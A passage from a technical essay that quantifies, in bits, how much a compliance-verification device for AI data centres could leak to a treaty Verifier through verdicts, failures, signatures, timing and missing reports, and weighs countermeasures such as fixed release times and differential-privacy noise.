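- **Other recipients.** In the tests, the auditor sent material from the files to Google's Gemini model for analysis. The 80 bits limit what the Verifier learns and say nothing about Google.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer-science papers, with software standing in for the secure hardware. Each audit covered five broad questions, such as whether the code did what the paper described, which the Verifier broke down into smaller ones. It asked between 23 and 54 questions per audit, and more than 40 in seven of the 21. At 2 bits each, 54 questions could leak 108 bits. A limit of 40 questions per session would limit what the Prover leaks, but it would have cut those seven audits short if each had been a single session.

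### When failures are rare

A Prover who complies will seldom fail, and an agreement can turn this into a much lower limit. Suppose the device can report at most two failures in 365 days and no errors. There is one history with no failures, 365 with one, and 365 × 364 / 2 = 66,430 with two:

1 + 365 + 66,430 = 66,796 histories, and log<sub>2</sub> 66,796 ≈ 16.0 bits

This is less than a twentieth of the 365 bits that an unrestricted stream could leak. With a limit of one failure the figure is 8.5 bits, with five it is 35.6, and with ten it is 63.2.

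Almost all of these bits come from the dates. Cankaya's estimate of one bit per deliberate fault makes sense if the Verifier can learn only whether a fault happened at an agreed moment. But if the secret can influence which of 365 days has the fault, one fault can reveal up to 8.5 bits. A negotiator who allowed 16 faults a year and expected to lose 16 bits would greatly underestimate the leak.

The saving also requires the device to enforce the limit. If "fail" verdicts are only expected to be rare, sequences with three or more of them are still possible, and someone who has tampered with the device can use those sequences to send information. Without an enforced limit, a year's stream of verdicts has a min-capacity of 365 bits, even if the device has never issued a "fail".

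One way to enforce the limit is to stop reporting. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes an algorithm called Thresholdout that protects a reserved set of data this way. The algorithm uses one unit of a budget whenever an analyst's result differs too much between the open data and the reserved data, and it stops answering questions when the budget runs out. A compliance device could likewise end its stream at the second failure. There would still be 66,796 possible histories, because the verdicts up to that point already determine when the stream ends.

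This protection would weaken the Verifier's oversight, because a Prover who had failed twice by March could ignore the cap until December without the Verifier noticing. The agreement would need some consequence for the second failure, such as an inspection, and anything the inspectors learned would add to the 16 bits.

### Rules that leak slowly and rules that leak steadily

Mestel showed that this contrast between 16 bits and 365 is part of a general pattern. He considered a system with a finite number of internal states that interacts with two people, one of whom knows a secret. If the system makes no random errors, the leakage to the other person over *n* steps grows either in proportion to *n* or no faster than log *n*. An efficient algorithm can determine which case applies.

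Because the device has finite memory, its leakage over *n* rounds grows either linearly or logarithmically. If the secret can lead to either of two different outputs in some state, and the device later returns to that state in both cases, the choice keeps recurring. Each recurrence doubles the number of histories and adds another bit. If no state allows this, every free choice moves the device to a state from which it can't come back. The device can make only a limited number of such moves, say *m*, so the Verifier learns little more than their dates. There are roughly *n*<sup>*m*</sup> ways to choose *m* dates, so the leakage grows like *m* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. The underlying theorem, from Mestel (2017), *Widths of regular and context-free languages*, is that the number of histories grows either as a power of *n* or exponentially.

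His example of slow growth is a scheduler for a shared machine, where one user can interrupt the other once, for any length of time. The interrupted user learns when the interruption began and ended, which is about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits over *n* steps. He contrasts this with a relay that passes on one of two messages at every step and so leaks *n* bits in the same time.

Applied to the data centre, the same counting gives these upper limits, with ten years taken as 3,650 days:

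| Reporting rule | Growth | Bits in 1 year | Bits in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, on the agreement's last day | none | 1 | 1 |
| Daily verdict that stays at "fail" after the first failure | logarithmic | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| Daily verdict that ends for good at the second failure | logarithmic | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| One verdict a year | linear | 1 | 10 |
| Daily verdict, with at most two failures each year | linear | 16.0 | 160 |
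| Daily verdict with no limit on failures | linear | 365 | 3,650 |

Two of the daily rules each leak 16 bits in the first year but different amounts after that. One allows two failures per year and resets every January, so the device leaks another 16 bits each year. The other allows two failures over the device's lifetime, so leakage grows more slowly after the first year.

Mestel suggests treating logarithmic leakage as safe and linear leakage as dangerous, because linear leakage makes guessing a long key exponentially easier. He adds that these labels won't suit every situation, and they fit an arms agreement poorly. A yearly verdict counts as "dangerous" because its leakage is linear, but it leaks only 10 bits in a decade, less than either of the "safe" daily rules. And 16 bits may be far too many if the secret is a fleet size of 4 bits. Negotiators would do better to calculate the total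 for the agreement's actual length, and use the growth rate to estimate how much more would leak if they extended it.

The theorem covers devices without random errors, and in 2019 Mestel left the case of known error probabilities open. A cautious Prover can still use the theorem by assuming that an accomplice of the Verifier controls every random event, because Mestel notes that the split still holds under that assumption.

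### Repeated looks at one secret

When the secret stays the same, adding up the limits for individual verdicts can greatly overstate the leak. Suppose the Verifier wants to know whether the data centre has more than 100,000 chips, and a noisy device answers this question every day with 90% accuracy. One answer has a min-capacity of log<sub>2</sub> 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits, so nine answers seem to allow 7.6 bits. But a yes-or-no fact contains only 1 bit. If the Verifier believes the majority of the answers, its progress looks like this:

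| Answers so far | Chance that the majority is right | Actual min-capacity | Sum of the daily limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 3 | 97.2% | 0.96 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0.99 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.999 bits | 7.6 bits |

*Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is typical. If the observations are independent and all follow the same channel table, the leakage approaches a ceiling exponentially fast, while the sum of the individual limits generally grows forever. For min-capacity, the ceiling is the logarithm of the number of different rows in the table. The speed depends on how hard the two most similar rows are to tell apart. For the device with 90% accuracy, each further answer eventually shrinks the remaining gap to about 60% of its previous size.

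A much noisier device leaks far more slowly. If its answers are right 51% of the time, the daily limits add up to 10.4 bits over a year, but the actual leak is about 0.38 bits, and the Verifier's best guess is right about 65% of the time. Fresh noise each day only delays the Verifier, because the errors eventually average out.

How much the ceiling helps depends on whether the secret changes. A fleet size that stays in one of 16 classes can never leak more than 4 bits, however long the stream. The daily load can change, so each day adds a new 10-bit secret and raises the ceiling. If the load stayed at one level all year and both sides knew it would, the error-free device would repeat the same verdict 365 times and leak 1 bit in total, because its table has only two kinds of row.

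Wu and colleagues describe long-run behaviour and report that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate numbers of observations, so for a single year it is better to calculate the leakage directly, as above. They also assume that every observation follows the same table, which rules out a Verifier who changes its question after each answer. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) found almost no published bounds on adaptive questioning for the family of measures it studies. The ceiling doesn't depend on such bounds, because no series of questions can reveal more than the secret contains. A Prover can therefore calculate one limit from the number of histories and another from the size of the secret, and use the smaller.

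### Counting the whole message

Besides the verdict, a message usually contains other data, which may include an error code, a serial number, a counter, and a digital signature that proves which device sent it. Any part that can vary in a way the Verifier can't predict multiplies the number of possible histories.

Arms controllers ran into this problem during the Cold War. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes a US plan to shuttle 100 missiles among 1,000 launch sites so that the Soviet Union wouldn't know where they were. A sealed unit at each site would report "missile" or "no missile", along with a checksum from a cryptographic module that the Soviets had built. The Soviets could query every site to confirm there were no more than 100 missiles. Gus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories realised that the module could hide the site's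 location in the checksum. Ten bits are enough to single out one site in 1,000. The National Security Agency accepted this in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

The United States never used the scheme, reportedly because of its cost. A reader of the blog doubted some of the background, including which missile was involved. But *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) confirms that the idea of such a hidden channel came from systems for verifying treaties.

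His simplest example uses an encryption method with two different ciphertexts for each message. Anyone who decrypts either one finds the agreed message and nothing else, but a receiver who is in on the trick learns one extra bit from which ciphertext arrived. Signatures offer much more room. In the two signature schemes he examined, the hidden message could be as long as the open one, and an outsider would find it as hard to detect as to break the scheme itself. (A mathematician soon broke one of the two, but the other didn't share its weakness.)

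Some widely used signature schemes have the same problem. For each signature, the Digital Signature Algorithm needs a *nonce*, a secret number that the signer normally picks at random. A dishonest device can use its hidden message as the nonce, and a receiver who knows the signing key can work it out. *DSA Security Enhancement through Efficient Nonce Generation* (2015) notes that this message can be as long as the nonce, which is often 256 bits. A single signed "pass" could then reveal far more than a year of unsigned verdicts could under the two-failure rule.

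The remedy is to take away the device's choice of nonce. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) describes RFC 6979, a published variant of the elliptic-curve version of the algorithm, which computes the nonce from the message and the signing key. The same message always gets the same signature, so the signature adds no histories. Someone still has to check that the device follows the rule, because nobody can tell from the signature alone how the device chose the nonce. A Prover with a copy of the key could recompute each signature and compare it with the device's before the message leaves the building.

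The table gives the limits for several versions of the daily message:

| Contents of the daily message | Bits per day | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" or "fail" | 1 | 365 |
| The same, plus a counter that rises by one each day | 1 | 365 |
| The same, plus a signature with a computed nonce | 1 | 365 |
| "Pass", "fail" or one of 16 error codes | 4.2 | 1,522 |
| "Pass" or "fail", plus a 32-bit count of records checked | 33 | 12,045 |
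| "Pass" or "fail", plus a signature with a free 256-bit nonce | 257 | 93,805 |

The daily counter leaks nothing because the Verifier already knows what its value will be. The count of records can leak information because it depends on how busy the data centre was, so the Prover has to allow for all 32 bits unless the software can produce only a few of the possible values. Smith (2012), in *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage*, outlined a way to check this from a program's code. The method looks for patterns that each pair of output bits must follow, such as never both being 1, and uses them to set an upper limit on the number of different outputs the program can produce.

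## The bits carried by timing and by missing verdicts

The 365-bit limit on a year of "pass" or "fail" verdicts holds only if each verdict arrives when the Verifier expects it. If the data centre's device can send its daily verdict in any of 24 hourly slots, its choice of hour can carry another log<sub>2</sub> 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. Over a year, that can add about 1,670 bits, more than four times as many as the verdicts carry.

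An honest device can leak this way by accident. On busy days it may have more records to check and finish later, say by one hour for every 43 levels of load. A "pass" by itself leaves 1,000 possible load levels, and knowing that it came in the tenth slot narrows them to 43. Security researchers call an accidental leak like this a *side channel*. In a *covert channel*, someone deliberately tampers with the device so that the timing of its verdicts encodes a secret, such as a piece of the model's weights. The same upper limit applies to both, because it depends only on how many histories the Verifier can tell apart.

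The limit rises quickly with the precision to which the device can control its release and the Verifier can read it:

| Precision of the arrival time | Bits per verdict | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 4.6 | 1,674 |
| Minute | 10.5 | 3,830 |
| Second | 16.4 | 5,986 |
| Millisecond | 26.4 | 9,623 |

A proof that the verdicts' contents are harmless doesn't cover what their timing or absence reveals. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) notes that proving encryption secure against someone who sees only the encrypted message doesn't prove it secure against someone who also times the message. It also describes a device with a hidden counter that has no visible effect until a maintenance message reveals whether the count is odd or even. A tester who looked only at ordinary messages would find no leak.

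Programmers usually try to prevent timing leaks by writing "constant-time" code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret, but this is hard to do. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, found that people define the term differently, and located a leak in the way programs load private keys, which is outside the code that constant-time rules normally cover. He confirmed the leak in OpenSSL and BoringSSL, two widely used encryption libraries. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found side channels in their own confidential-computing platform that an insider could have used to get around its privacy guarantee. A Prover would be unwise to rely on a verdict device's code having no such flaws. It is safer to assume that the device may finish at a revealing time, and to control when its message leaves the building.

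### Why random delays disappoint

The Prover could hold each verdict for a random time, say anything from 0 to 23 hours with equal odds. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, recommend measuring what remains with maximal leakage, which has the same formula as min-capacity. A verdict that is ready in a given slot can now arrive in that slot or any of the next 23, each with probability 1/24. There are 47 possible arrival slots in all, and the largest entry in each column of the channel table is 1/24, so the timing leaks at most

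log<sub>2</sub> (47/24) ≈ 0.97 bits per verdict

That is a large improvement on 4.6 bits, but it still comes to 354 bits a year.

The Shannon capacity is nearly the same, 23/24 ≈ 0.96 bits a verdict. A tampered device could reach this rate despite the random delay by finishing in either the first slot or the last and ignoring the 22 in between. After the delay, the two cases overlap in only one arrival slot, so the Verifier can read the intended bit on 23 days out of 24. Stretching the random delay to a full week would cut the min-capacity to 0.19 bits a verdict, but the verdicts would then arrive three and a half days late on average and still leak up to 68 bits a year. No finite delay brings the rate to zero, so the total leak keeps growing in proportion to time as long as each day's timing can carry something new.

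Random delay hardly protects a secret that stays the same. If the size of the fleet makes the device finish in the same hour every time, the Verifier can look for the earliest arrival. With delays of 0 to 23 hours, the earliest arrival in a month falls in the true hour 72% of the time, and the earliest in a year almost certainly does.

Holding every verdict until the last slot of the day works much better than the random delay. If all 24 slots are equally likely, the average wait is the same 11.5 hours, but the timing leaks nothing. Wu, Wagner and Suh proved a general version of this. When a signal can be delayed but not sent early, and longer delays are worse, the best way to meet a limit on maximal leakage is to round the times by a fixed rule, or to alternate between two such rules. They tried this on RSA decryption, whose running time depends on the private key, using keys of only 16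 bits so that they could time every one. With 5% extra delay, the best protection leaked 1.69 bits per observation. It used a rule with three release times 78% of the time and a rule with four release times the rest of the time.

Under a fixed rule, the same true time always produces the same release time, so the Verifier gains nothing by averaging. Minimising mutual information instead typically leads to random delays, which is another reason to prefer min-capacity. However, the result assumes that the observer only watches, whereas a Verifier can often choose what the device checks.

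### Rounding to a few release times

Rounding by a fixed rule is called *bucketing*. The designer divides the possible running times into intervals and makes each result wait until the end of its interval (Doychev, 2016, *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks*). If the data centre releases verdicts only at noon and midnight, their timing leaks at most 1 bit a day.

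Köpf and Dürmuth proved a much lower limit in 2009 for cryptographic systems that also use *blinding*. Blinding scrambles each input at random before the secret key touches it, so an attacker can't choose inputs whose running times would be informative. For *b* possible release times and *n* measurements, Doychev gives their limit as

(*b* − 1) log<sub>2</sub> (*n* + 1) bits

With blinding, the running times behave like independent draws from a distribution that depends only on the key. The attacker can therefore learn only from how many times each release time occurred, not from the order. With *n* measurements and *b* possible release times, each count lies between 0 and *n*, and *b* − 1 of the counts determine the last, so there are at most (*n* + 1)<sup>*b*−1</sup> distinguishable results. For 365 measurements, the leak is at most 8.5 bits with two release times and 196 bits with 24.

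In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) tightened these limits and expressed them as min-entropy leakage. They also showed that blinding and bucketing together preserve *semantic security*, the standard requirement that an attacker with realistic computing power learns nothing useful about a message from its encrypted form.

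The safe figure for noon and midnight releases remains 365 bits a year. The 8.5-bit figure would apply if the timing depended on an unchanging secret, such as the fleet size, plus random daily variation. But the daily load changes, so the order of early and late verdicts also carries information, and a tampered device could use that order as a code.

Doychev also asked when a slightly leaky system is worth having. In his model, a defender picks a key length and a number of release times, and an attacker divides a fixed amount of time between measuring and computing. For some settings, a longer key with leaky timing was as secure as a shorter key with constant timing, and ran faster. A Prover whose secret is a 4-bit fleet size can't make this trade, because the secret can't be made longer.

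Terauchi and Antonopoulos then showed, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, that bucketing alone can fail completely, even with only two release times. In one of their examples, a program's running time is the sum of a secret number and a number the attacker picks. In the data centre, the time a check takes might similarly depend on the sum of the load level and the number of records the Verifier asks to see. Suppose the verdict comes at noon if that sum is at most 1,024, and at midnight otherwise. By varying the number of records, the Verifier can run the same halving search as with threshold questions and find the exact level of one day's load in ten checks.

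A simpler example in the same paper needs no adaptive questioning. The attacker names a position in the secret, and the release time reveals whether that bit is 0 or 1. The attacker therefore learns an *n*-bit secret in *n* questions.

Neither attack breaks the counting bound, which allows ten such checks to leak all 10 bits of a day's load. Terauchi and Antonopoulos object that a capacity measure would miss the danger because it rates a two-bucket channel at only 1 bit. Their objection is fair when the measure covers a single observation, but a limit on the yearly total would have revealed the problem. Their examples do show that having few release times does not protect a secret from unlimited questioning.

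They also proved that bucketing works if the attacker's choices don't affect the running time. An unchanging secret then always falls into the same one of *k* buckets, so repeating the question reveals nothing more. If an attacker who ignores timing has a chance of at most *ε* of recovering the secret, their theorem limits the chance with timing to 1 − 1/*k* + *ε*. For two buckets this is 1/2 + *ε*, which is too high to be reassuring. The coin-tossing argument behind min-capacity gives a far better limit of *kε*, because an attacker without a clock could guess the bucket and be right one time in *k*. The practical lesson for the data centre is to fix in advance how many records the Verifier may challenge each day.

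A designer who buckets release times can also underestimate the leak by counting the times separately from the contents. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) gives an example in which an attacker can tell ten kinds of secret apart by timing. After rounding to two release times, an attacker who also sees the program's ordinary outputs can still distinguish at least seven kinds, although timing alone would separate only two.

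If verdicts are released at a single fixed time, such as midnight, the timing of a punctual verdict reveals nothing. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) lists the usual objections to fixed timing. Every computation has to take as long as the slowest one, and the program must either leave out some of its data or reveal the largest amount it can accept. These drawbacks are serious for a database that answers thousands of queries, but matter much less for one verdict a day. The device can allow enough time for a data centre at full capacity, and both sides already know that level 1,024 is the maximum. Fixed timing still leaves the problem of what to do when a verdict isn't ready by midnight.

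### A schedule that changes only after a miss

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, place a separate mechanism between a system and its observer, which delays outputs so that their timing reveals only a bounded amount. The designer can choose any bound and pays for a lower one in speed. The mechanism predicts when outputs will be ready and then holds the system to its predictions. A simple version for the data centre would work like this:

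1. The schedule starts with one release every midnight, and both sides know it.
2. A verdict that is ready early waits for its scheduled time, so a punctual release doesn't show when the device finished.
3. If a verdict isn't ready at its scheduled time, nothing goes out. The interval doubles, and from then on the mechanism releases the waiting verdicts every two days.
4. Each further miss doubles the interval again, to four days, then eight.

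The Verifier can predict every release until the next miss, so the timing reveals only which scheduled releases failed. There can't be many of these. By the time of the *N*th miss, at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> = 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 days have passed, so in *T* days there are at most log<sub>2</sub> (*T* + 1) misses. Each can fall on one of *T* days or not happen at all, which gives

timing leakage ≤ ( log<sub>2</sub> (*T* + 1) )<sup>2</sup>

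For a year, the formula gives about 73 bits. This is too high, because the formula includes many combinations of dates that the schedule makes impossible. At most eight misses fit into a year, and counting only the possible histories gives about 132 million, or 27 bits.

The table compares upper limits on what the timing alone can leak, leaving out the contents of the verdicts:

| Release rule | Bits in 1 year | Bits in 10 years |
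|---|---|---|
| Any of 24 hourly slots | 1,674 | 16,735 |
| Noon or midnight | 365 | 3,650 |
| Any hourly slot, plus a random delay of 0 to 23 hours | 354 | 3,539 |
| Daily at first, with the interval doubling after each miss | 73 | 140 |
| Every midnight, without exception | 0 | 0 |

Mestel proved that growth follows one of two patterns in devices with finite memory. Growth with the square of the logarithm falls between them, which is consistent with the proof because a device that can keep doubling its interval forever needs ever more memory to track it.

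The bound requires that neither the first schedule nor the rule for changing it depend on anything secret. The mechanism that releases the verdicts must be separate from the device that produces them, because a tampered device could ignore the schedule. The interval must also never be reset. If the schedule went back to daily releases every January, the device could leak 27 bits each year, or 270 in a decade, compared with fewer than 140 in a decade without resets. In 2011 the same three researchers extended the method to systems that answer requests, and let the predictions use any public information. A data centre could then announce a maintenance day in advance, and its silence that day would not count as a miss.

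Predictive mitigation suits web servers better than arms agreements. After five misses, the Verifier would receive verdicts from the data centre only once every 32 days, so a Prover who wanted less oversight would only have to be late a few times. It seems better to keep the midnight release and agree on a limit for missing verdicts.

### Cleaning the output link

Something still has to ensure that messages leave at midnight and carry nothing extra, but neither side trusts the other's equipment to do it. Cankaya's draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a link that each side can check.

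The Verifier's computer sends its message as light through an optical fibre. A splitter, little more than two fused strands of glass, gives the Prover an identical copy to compare with its own calculation. Equipment the Prover controls then converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light. This removes anything the Verifier's computer may have hidden in the light itself, such as small shifts in wavelength. A second splitter returns a copy of the cleaned message to the Verifier's computer, which checks that the Prover hasn't altered it.

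The conversion step also controls timing, because the Prover's equipment can hold messages and send them later. Cankaya suggests sending them either in batches or at random times, and expects both to defeat timing channels. Based on the figures for random delays, he seems too optimistic about random times, which would still leak up to about 1 bit per verdict in the data centre's case. Batches at fixed times are the better choice.

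The network taps that record the data centre's traffic send hashes without timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message that nobody would be able to check. Instead, both sides note when each hash arrives. If a tap sends one hash for every group of packets, the hourly count also shows how busy the network was, even if every verdict arrives exactly at midnight. Sending hashes at a constant rate, with dummy hashes in quiet periods, would remove that signal.

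Parts of this already exist. Cankaya points to NetWarden, a device that researchers at Rice University built on a programmable network switch. It erases hidden signals in the timing and headers of high-speed network traffic.

### Verdicts that never arrive

Even over a clean link, a missing verdict can carry information, because the Verifier will notice the gap. In Cankaya's design, the Verifier's computer can't release a result unless the Prover's computer agrees, but the Verifier's computer can disagree on purpose. This stops the release, and the Verifier outside learns whatever it had arranged with its computer for a missing verdict to mean. Cankaya traces this problem to earlier work by Yen and Joye on computers that leak secrets through deliberate faults.

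Designs with a single shared device have a similar weakness, because a tampered device can report "fail" on a day when the Prover complied. The limit of 16 bits for two failures a year already covers this, since it applies whether or not the failures are real.

Cankaya's answer to deliberate faults is the agreed allowance, with an investigation if faults exceed it. His figure of one bit per fault is too low because, as with failures, most of the information is in the dates. Suppose the agreement allows two failures and four missing verdicts a year, and every other verdict arrives at midnight. There are about 48 trillion ways to place up to two failures and up to four missing verdicts among 365 days, and log<sub>2</sub> of that is about 45 bits. Allowing four missing verdicts therefore adds about 29 bits to the 16 from failures alone, whereas Cankaya's figure would add only four.

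| Missing verdicts allowed per year, besides two failures | Bits per year |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 45 |
| 10 | 79 |

The stream must end, or the investigation must begin, at the fourth gap. If the Verifier could also observe a fifth gap, the date of that gap would add to the total.

Two details of the design could increase the leak. Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can end early: the Prover's data are missing or don't match their hashes, the repeated computation gives a different output, or the two computers disagree. If the Verifier learned the reason for each gap, the leak would rise from 45 bits to about 52. Reporting on each workload separately is the bigger risk. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. With a million visible results a day, four missing ones could reveal 109 bits, because the gaps could fall in many more places.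 Bundling each day's results into one verdict keeps this at 29 bits.

A gap doesn't show who caused it. Cankaya notes that a failed check may come from an attempt to cheat, a stray cosmic ray or a software mistake. He wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn what ordinary malfunctions look like, and to agree on a series of steps that disclose more and more until they establish a definite cause. An adversary can trigger faults on purpose and claim they are malfunctions, up to the agreed limit, so the Prover should assume that every permitted gap carries a message. The investigations would also disclose information that the 45 bits don't include.

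The more reliable the equipment, the smaller the allowance can be. If an honest data centre's device breaks down on one day in a hundred, the data centre will reach its fourth missing verdict in about half of all years, and the two governments will often be investigating each other. An allowance of ten would reduce this to roughly one year in 240, but would raise the limit to 79 bits. If the device broke down on only one day in a thousand, an honest data centre would reach a fourth missing verdict less than once in a thousand years, and the limit could stay at 45 bits.

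## What differential-privacy noise adds and costs

A limit on failures and a fixed release time both reduce the number of histories the Verifier can receive. The Prover could instead have the device randomly report the wrong answer some of the time, which makes each verdict less reliable. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues introduced in 2006, is the standard way to specify such noise. The US Census Bureau used it for its 2020 census tables.

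The definition compares two datasets that differ in a single record, such as one person's census form. A randomised procedure *K* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of outputs,

Pr[ *K*(*D*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[ *K*(*D′*) ∈ *S* ]

The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At *ε* = 0, the output doesn't depend on the data. At *ε* = 1, changing one record can make an output at most *e* ≈ 2.72 times as likely. Like min-capacity, *ε* is a property of the channel table and doesn't depend on what the observer already knows.

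### Flipping a verdict at random

The data centre's error-free device isn't differentially private for any *ε*, because "fail" has probability 1 above the cap and 0 below it. *Randomised response* fixes this. The name comes from a survey method in which people toss a coin in private to decide whether to answer an embarrassing question truthfully. If the protected record is one day's true verdict, the device reports it correctly with probability

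*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>)

and flips it otherwise. At *ε* = 1 it flips about 27% of verdicts. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, explain the guarantee as a limit on anyone who tries to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. The rates of false alarms and missed detections must satisfy

false alarms + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × missed detections ≥ 1

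and the same with the two rates swapped. At *ε* = 1 they can't both be below 27%, which is the error rate of a Verifier who simply believes every noisy verdict.

Both columns of the channel table now have a largest entry of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>), so the two capacities are

min-capacity = log<sub>2</sub> ( 2*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>) )

Shannon capacity = 1 + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *q*)

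where *q* is the share of verdicts that the device flips.

| *ε* | Verdicts flipped | Min-capacity | Shannon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.07 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.32 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.55 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.82 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.99 bits | 0.94 bits |
| no noise | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Noise looks much more effective when measured by Shannon capacity than by min-capacity. At *ε* = 1, it removes 84% of the Shannon capacity but only 45% of the min-capacity. A Prover worried about its secrets being guessed should use the 45% figure.

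### From epsilon to bits

Barthe and Köpf (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, proved that no *ε*-differentially private procedure can leak more about a one-bit secret than randomised response does. Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*, report this limit as log<sub>2</sub> ( 2*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>) ) bits, however many different outputs the procedure has. The proof sorts the outputs into two groups, according to which value of the secret makes them more likely, and so turns any such procedure into one with two outputs without changing the leakage.

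For larger databases, Barthe and Köpf gave a bound that was not always tight. They also showed that no single limit could work for every size, since the best possible bound for *u* yes-or-no records is at least *u* times the one-bit figure. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that this is the exact bound and extended it to records with any number of values. If a database has *u* records and each can take *v* values, then for every prior

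min-entropy leakage ≤ *u* log<sub>2</sub> ( *v e*<sup>*ε*</sup> / (*v* − 1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>) )

The argument depends on how many databases lie at each distance from a given one, a regular pattern that Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, study in detail. A short version goes like this:

1. Take any column of the channel table and call its largest entry *m*. Changing one record can shrink an entry by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, so a database that differs in *d* records has an entry of at least *m e*<sup>−*εd*</sup>.
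2. Adding up the column over all databases therefore gives at least *m* (1 + (*v* − 1) *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup>)<sup>*u*</sup>.
3. The table has *v*<sup>*u*</sup> rows, and each adds up to 1, so all the columns together add up to *v*<sup>*u*</sup>.
4. The sum of the columns' largest entries is therefore at most *v*<sup>*u*</sup> / (1 + (*v* − 1) *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup>)<sup>*u*</sup>, and the logarithm of this is the bound.

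The bound is tight because randomised response on every record reaches it. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a database of eye colours for Alice and Bob, where each person's entry is blue, black or missing, so *u* = 2 and *v* = 3. The procedure reports each entry correctly with probability *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> / (2 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>), or 58% at *ε* = 1, and otherwise picks one of the two wrong values. An observer who initially considers all nine combinations equally likely can then guess both entries correctly 33% of the time, up from 11%. This is a leak of 1.58 bits, the maximum the theorem allows.

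For a year of pass-or-fail verdicts, *u* = 365 and *v* = 2, and the bound at *ε* = 1 is 200 bits. If the records are the daily loads, with 1,024 possible values each, the bound rises to 526 bits, more than the 365 bits the verdicts could leak without noise. The bound is this high because it covers every possible kind of output, including a noisy report of the load itself. Alvim and colleagues also give a smaller bound for procedures with few outputs. For example, a single yes-or-no answer computed from 365 yes-or-no records can leak at most 1 bit, although the general bound is 200 bits.

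The converse fails, since a procedure can leak almost nothing on average and still not be differentially private. The following example is adapted from *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010). Suppose a device names one of the 1,024 load levels at random each day, but never the true one. Its min-capacity is log<sub>2</sub> (1,024/1,023) ≈ 0.0014 bits. Yet it isn't differentially private for any finite *ε*, because the probability of naming a given level is 0 when that level is the true one and positive otherwise. Min-entropy leakage averages over outputs, while differential privacy applies to each output separately.

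### Noise as a second stage

A noisy verdict is the output of two channels in a row. The first turns the load into a true verdict, and the second sometimes flips it. Espinoza and Smith proved in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade* (2012) that the min-capacity of two channels in a row can't exceed that of either one.

For one particular prior, only the first stage gives a safe limit. A Verifier who starts with equal odds on every level is so confident of a "pass" that, at *ε* = 1, its best guess about the true verdict is "pass" whatever the noisy verdict is. The second (noise) stage therefore has a min-entropy leakage of zero for this prior. But the noisy verdict still improves the Verifier's guess about the level by 0.55 bits, a leak that a Prover would miss by checking only the noise stage against a typical prior.

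The theorem is useful when failures are rare. Suppose the first stage can produce at most two failures a year, which limits it to 16 bits. After random flipping at *ε* = 1, the Verifier sees about 98 reported failures in a typical year, and any of the 2<sup>365</sup> possible sequences could occur. The 16-bit limit still holds because the noise can't add information about the load, although someone who looked only at the noisy outputs would calculate 200 bits.

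The actual leak is even smaller. Every permitted history differs from a year of passes in at most two verdicts, so it can make any output at most *e*<sup>2*ε*</sup> times as likely as a year of passes would. With *ε* = 1, the min-capacity is therefore at most log<sub>2</sub> *e*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.9 bits. This bound holds only if the noisy stream runs until the end of the year. If the stream stopped at the second true failure, the date of the last verdict would reveal when that failure happened, and only the 16-bit limit would apply.

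The two stages should also run on separate machines. If the machine that adds the noise receives only the true verdicts, tampering with its random numbers can't push the leak above 16 bits. If one machine handles both stages, whoever controls its random numbers can use the noisy stream to send up to 365 bits about the load.

### The price in false alarms

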